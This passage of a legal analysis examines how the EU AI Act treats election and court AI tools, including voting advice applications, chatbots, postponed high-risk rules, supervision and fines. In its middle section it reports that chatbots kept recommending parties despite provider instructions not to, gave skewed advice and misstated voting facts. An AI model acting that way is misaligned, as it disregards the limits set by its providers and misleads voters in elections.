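It is less clear how far changed opinions turn into votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which found that AI could persuade people to sign real petitions and donate money. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour, so a 10-point shift in a survey could mean a much larger or smaller change in votes.

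In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results are good evidence about campaign chatbots but show very little about unintended influence.

### Voting advice applications

The European Commission counts AI-based voting advice applications as high-risk because their recommendations "can steer preferences" towards a party. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own position that the capacity to influence voters is not enough to make a tool high-risk. A better justification is that these tools exist to help people decide how to vote, and a tool can be intended to influence that decision without favouring any party.

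Many of these applications may fall outside point 8(b) anyway because they are not AI. The Commission says that a static questionnaire with fixed scoring would not qualify as AI. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) describes a common method and says that Germany's popular Wahl-O-Mat uses a version of it. For each issue, the application multiplies the distance between the voter's position and a party's by how important the issue is to the voter. It adds up the results for each party, and the party with the lowest total is the best match.

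Suppose a voter is at 9 on an 11-point immigration scale, with an importance of 5, and at 3 on a climate scale, with an importance of 2. Party A is at 10 and 9, so its total is 5 × 1 + 2 × 6 = 17. Party B is at 6 and 3, so its total is 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15. B's lower total makes it the better match. If climate had an importance of 1, A's total would fall to 11 and A would be the better match.

Fixed scoring can also steer voters. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss platform Smartvote, which found that seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of distance can substantially change the recommendations. But critics can inspect a fixed formula and recalculate the result. An application that uses AI to choose each question based on earlier answers is harder to check, and its provider has much more reason to assume that it is high-risk.

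The filter is unlikely to help such a provider. Recommending a party is the tool's main task, and inferring someone's political preferences from their answers is profiling if the answers are personal data.

### Ordinary feeds and general chatbots

The European Commission does not classify general recommender systems that happen to suggest political content as high-risk, though it concedes that they can influence political opinions. Recommender systems that specialise in political advertising are high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy wants a separate category for feeds tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. A feed that a platform tuned to help one party would already meet both conditions, though proving the intention could be difficult.

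General chatbots are the hardest tools to classify. The Commission puts them outside point 8(b) if they have "sufficient safeguards", such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about elections. It doesn't directly say whether a chatbot without such safeguards is high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy takes the passage to mean that regulators could treat such a chatbot like a dedicated voting advice application. The Partnership welcomes that result but wants the Commission to state the rule explicitly and explain which safeguards are enough.

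Such a rule has a weak legal basis, because point 8(b) requires the provider to intend the use, and failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. The wording of the Act favours this narrower reading, at least where the provider doesn't promote the chatbot for voting advice. One could still argue that a provider who knows that people ask for voting advice, and designs a chatbot that gives it, has made advice part of the chatbot's purpose. A provider who wants to stay outside point 8(b) should therefore make the chatbot refuse to give voting advice.

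Chatbots have not reliably refused to recommend candidates or parties. OpenAI said before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested usually recommended a party when pressed. Just before the November 2026 US midterms, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were still recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. A wrong polling date could keep someone from voting, but a chatbot meant only to inform would still fall outside point 8(b), because nobody intended the effect on turnout.

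A Dutch test shows how unintended influence can arise. Before the election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with the established voting aids Kieskompas and StemWijzer (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and reports that the authority used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles. The chatbots' top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot.

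*Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a profile matched their positions perfectly. According to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, the authority did not think the bias was deliberate and attributed it to the way chatbots work. The test shows that advice can be badly skewed unintentionally, but it did not measure whether real voters would follow that advice.

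Atkinson and Saproza used real voters' opinions. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, along with how important each issue was to them. They compared its recommendations with those of the distance formula, using experts' estimates of the parties' positions:

- Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula recommended it to about 20%.
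- It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, against 5% for the formula.
- It agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters.
- For just over half, it chose a party closer to their views than the one they had actually voted for. For about 12%, it chose one further away.

The benefit was greatest for people with little formal education or interest in politics. The advice was useful to many voters but skewed overall, which is a good reason to require testing but not a good reason to ban the tool. Three issues are a weak basis for choosing a party, and the formula is only one possible standard. Even so, a shift of nine percentage points towards one party would matter in a real election if many people followed the advice. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the cause of the shift, but they suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data.

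### Legitimate influence and the neighbouring laws

The European Commission distinguishes legitimate influence from interference in response to the complaint that point 8(b) is too weak to protect elections. Trying to win votes is a normal part of politics, and point 8(b) is a product safety rule meant to make the tools for it trustworthy. The Commission leaves covert foreign manipulation, which is illegitimate, to other EU measures. This division is sensible because people running secret influence operations are unlikely to prepare technical documentation for a regulator. But it doesn't address the problem in the Dutch and German tests, where the influence was neither a campaign's legitimate aim nor foreign interference.

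Two other EU laws cover some of what point 8(b) leaves out. The Political Advertising Regulation applies to political advertisements whether or not they were made with AI. It requires a label and information about who paid, and restricts the use of personal data for targeting. A slogan from an unregulated drafting tool can therefore come under this law once a party pays to publish it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce the election risks they find, including unintended ones, so it covers the ordinary feeds that point 8(b) does not. The Commission regards these two laws and the AI Act as complementary, and an AI system built into a very large platform may have to comply with all three. It is less clear which law covers a chatbot that gives unpaid, accidentally skewed advice. Its answer is not normally a political advertisement, and the Digital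 Services Act applies only if the chatbot counts as one of the services it regulates.

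## What providers, courts and campaigns must do

Providers of court and election tools do not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for every use in Annex III. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act with the changes marked.

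The European Union says it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards, the guidance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard meets the requirements that standard covers. Without standards, each provider has to work out alone what, for example, an "appropriate level of accuracy" is. The new date is fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

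The delay leaves voters less protected. France, for example, elects a president in April 2027, before anyone has to meet the requirements for campaign chatbots. But legislators did not postpone the Act's general transparency rules in Article 50. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

### Systems already in use

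Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Only the first unit of a type and model has to go on sale before the deadline, so a firm that sells its first campaign chatbot in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers, including for the European Parliament elections of 2029. The firm may lose the exception sooner, because replacing the language model inside a chatbot would probably count as a significant change.

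Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Courts are almost certainly public authorities for this purpose, so OLGA, the Stuttgart court's assistant for diesel appeals, could run unchanged until then. If the court gave it a major new function in 2028, the rules would apply at once. Private arbitration bodies and political parties have no such deadline, so their old tools can stay outside the rules indefinitely.

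This gives providers a reason to launch or redesign their products before December 2027. The exception is reasonable for a court that bought a tool in good faith years ago, but hard to justify for a campaign product launched a month before the deadline.

### If the filter exempts the system

Under Article 6(4), the provider of an exempt tool, such as one that only sorts new claims by type, must write down why the tool is not high-risk and register itself and the tool in a public EU database. It must do both before the tool goes on the market or into service. National authorities can ask to see the written assessment. The provider of a tool outside point 8, such as a volunteer scheduler, has neither duty.

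The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. The legislators kept it because they consider it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they removed the short summary of why the system is exempt and the list of countries where it is available from the form. A journalist can still find out which of the filter's four conditions a provider relies on, but not the provider's reasoning, which makes a weak exemption harder to spot.

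Under Article 80, a national authority that doubts an exemption can reassess the system and give the provider a deadline to comply. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake therefore has a chance to correct it before being fined, and its written assessment is useful evidence of good faith.

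### If the system is high-risk

The provider of a high-risk system has more to do before launch:

1. **Manage the risks (Article 9).** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduces them to an acceptable level. It tests the system against thresholds set in advance. For a tool that handles airline claims, one threshold might be how often it may record the wrong cause of a cancellation.
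2. **Check the data (Article 10).** The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider also looks for harmful biases and corrects them.
3. **Document the system (Articles 11 to 13).** This includes technical documentation, automatic logs, and instructions that explain what the system can and cannot do. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation.
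4. **Make human oversight possible (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias.
5. **Make it accurate and secure (Article 15).** The provider states the level of accuracy in the instructions.
6. **Assess and register it (Articles 43 and 47 to 49).** The provider checks that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking used on many products sold in the EU, and registers the system.

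The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for doing all this consistently. A provider based outside the EU has to appoint a representative in the EU.

Several of these requirements suit court tools better than campaign tools. A judge can compare each extracted fact with the file, but nobody at a party can read thousands of conversations as they happen, so oversight of a chatbot will mostly mean sampling conversations and being able to switch it off. Accuracy is also harder to define for a system whose purpose is to persuade. The Act sets no minimum score, but a provider could measure how often the chatbot's factual statements are true, and should, because Hackenburg and colleagues found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

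The rules on bias leave a similar doubt about voting advice applications. Article 10 covers biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't mention favouring a party. Skewed advice arguably interferes with the right to vote, and a provider would do well to test for it. Such a test may require data on people's political opinions, which EU law specially protects. The new Article 4a lets providers use this protected data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must delete the protected data afterwards.

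Providers of point 8 systems assess their own conformity. Article 43 does not provide for an outside inspector before launch, though the Commission could add one through a delegated act. Authorities can demand the documentation and training data later, and the source code if other checks have failed. A court can at least insist on seeing test results before it buys a system. Later enforcement protects elections much less well, because an authority that finds a fault after polling day cannot undo its effect on the vote.

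Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it, correct faults and report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which is a long time in an election campaign, but must report a widespread infringement within two days.

### What courts owe and parties do not

Article 26 requires every deployer of a high-risk system to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority.

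Other duties depend on what kind of body the deployer is or whether it makes decisions about people. Most apply to courts but not to political parties.

| Duty | Court | Private arbitration body | Political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Yes | Only if it provides a public service | Normally no |
| Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
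| Register its use of the system (Article 49) | Yes | No | No |
| Explain the system's role in a decision (Article 86) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Normally no |

A court must complete the impact assessment before it first uses the system. The court describes how and how often it will use the tool, who could be affected, how the tool could harm them, who oversees it, and how people can complain. It sends the results to the supervisory authority on a template that the AI Office, part of the Commission, has to develop. Since the July amendments, a court can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

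A court must also check that the provider has registered the system, and may not use it if the provider has not. Database entries for point 8 systems are public, but those for law enforcement tools (point 6) are not, so a criminal court's tool that falls under both points may be listed in the restricted part of the database.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Judges already give reasons for their judgments, but those reasons need not mention software, whereas Article 86 would require an explanation of the tool's role. EU or national law can restrict this right, and supervisors cannot interfere with judicial work, so a litigant who gets no explanation would probably have to raise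 the matter on appeal.

A party that tries to persuade a voter does not normally make a decision about that voter, so the duties to inform and explain don't fit. Targeting is a harder case because software that selects who receives an advertisement does make a choice about individuals, and the wording of Article 26(11) is wide enough to cover it. The right to an explanation is less likely to apply, because seeing one advertisement rather than another rarely affects a person significantly.

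Voters therefore get less from the AI Act than litigants do. They can look up the provider's entry in the database, complain to an authority under Article 85, and expect a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. They cannot normally ask a political party for an impact assessment or an explanation under the Act. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not protect them much, since the chatbots in the 2025 experiments swayed people who knew what the chatbots were trying to do.

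Duties depend partly on who runs the tool. A public agency offering an AI-based voting advice application would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights and register its use, while a newspaper offering the same application would not normally have to do either.

### When a court or party becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition matters most for general chatbots.

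If a court instructs a general chatbot to summarise pleadings and suggest precedents, and offers it to its judges as a research assistant, the court has given the chatbot a purpose listed in point 8(a). It therefore becomes the provider and takes on the full set of duties, from risk management to the CE marking. A political party that sets up the same chatbot to canvass voters on its website is in the same position under point 8(b).

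The company behind the original chatbot must then help the new provider with documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the court would have to document a system whose inner workings it cannot see. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but a company that forbids the use is unlikely to sign one. Courts and political parties should therefore read the supplier's terms before they configure a chatbot.

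A judge who asks a general chatbot to explain a precedent is probably in a different position. The judge uses the chatbot for a listed task but does not redesign it or present it to anyone as a court tool. The Act's definitions favour this narrower reading, although Article 25 requires only a change of purpose, not a technical change, and could be read to cover any such use. The definitions base the intended purpose on the provider's own materials and have a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for using a system in a way that does not match that purpose. That term would cover little if every unintended use changed the purpose.

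Rather perversely, a court that carefully configures and tests a chatbot takes on all the duties of a provider, while a judge who pastes a pleading into an untested one may trigger none of the high-risk rules. Data protection and confidentiality rules still apply to the judge, and Article 4 requires the court to support its staff's understanding of AI. A court that officially instructs all its judges to use a particular chatbot for legal research would fall between these two cases and risks becoming a provider.

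### Who supervises

Under Article 74(8), each EU country must assign supervision of point 8 systems to its data protection authority or to another authority that meets the same conditions, including independence from government. The same article says supervision must not affect judges' independence or interfere with their judicial work. An authority can examine a vendor's error rates or order the vendor to fix a fault, but it cannot tell a judge how much weight to give the system's output in a case. It is less clear whether an authority could order a court to stop using its own tool while cases that depend on it are pending.

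The July amendments gave the AI Office exclusive power under Article 75 over two categories of systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has an exception for point 8, but only "as regards the administration of justice", so the exception covers court tools but not election tools. The second category has no exception for point 8.

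| Who is under supervision | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Provider of a court tool | National authority, unless the tool is part of a very large platform or search engine |
| Firm selling a campaign chatbot built on another company's model | National authority |
| AI company selling a campaign chatbot built on its own model | AI Office |
| Very large platform that uses AI to target political advertisements | AI Office |
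| Court or party using someone else's tool | National authority |

The AI Office can therefore supervise the company that made a campaign chatbot while a national authority supervises the party that uses it. A national authority that suspects a breach by the company can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has four months to say whether it will, so an election may well be over before it answers.

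The AI Office will also be the first to decide whether a popular general chatbot without safeguards against voting advice is an election tool, because the companies behind these chatbots usually develop the models too. This is practical, since a single office can build up expertise that 27 countries would struggle to match. But the Act treats the AI Office as the Commission, which is a political body. National supervisors of election tools have to be independent of government, and it's odd that the supervisor of the most widely used chatbots does not.

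### How large the fines can be

Article 99 caps fines for breaching most provider and deployer duties at €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

Take a campaign-software firm with a turnover of €20 million that sells a persuasive chatbot without assessing its conformity:

- 3% of €20 million is €600,000.
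- The fixed amount is €15 million.
- The firm is small, so the lower figure applies and the most it can pay is €600,000.

Under the rule for large companies, the maximum would be €15 million, which is three quarters of the firm's turnover. To qualify as small or medium-sized, a company needs fewer than 250 employees and a modest turnover or balance sheet. Its parent company's figures can count too, so a subsidiary of a large group could face the higher maximum. In July, the European Union extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. If the firm gave an authority misleading information, the maximum, calculated the same way, would be 1% of its turnover, or €200,000.

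These are upper limits, and an authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the firm cooperated. A fine of €600,000 may not deter a firm whose contracts for one national campaign are worth several times as much. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which is probably the greater threat during a campaign.

Political parties could face a higher maximum fine than the firms that supply them. A party that does no business is probably neither a company with turnover to measure nor a small enterprise, in which case its maximum fine is €15 million, even if the party is tiny. Fines must be proportionate, so one close to that amount is very unlikely.

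Courts may face no fines, because each country decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies. Article 99 also does not list the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights among the breaches subject to the €15 million maximum fine, so any penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.
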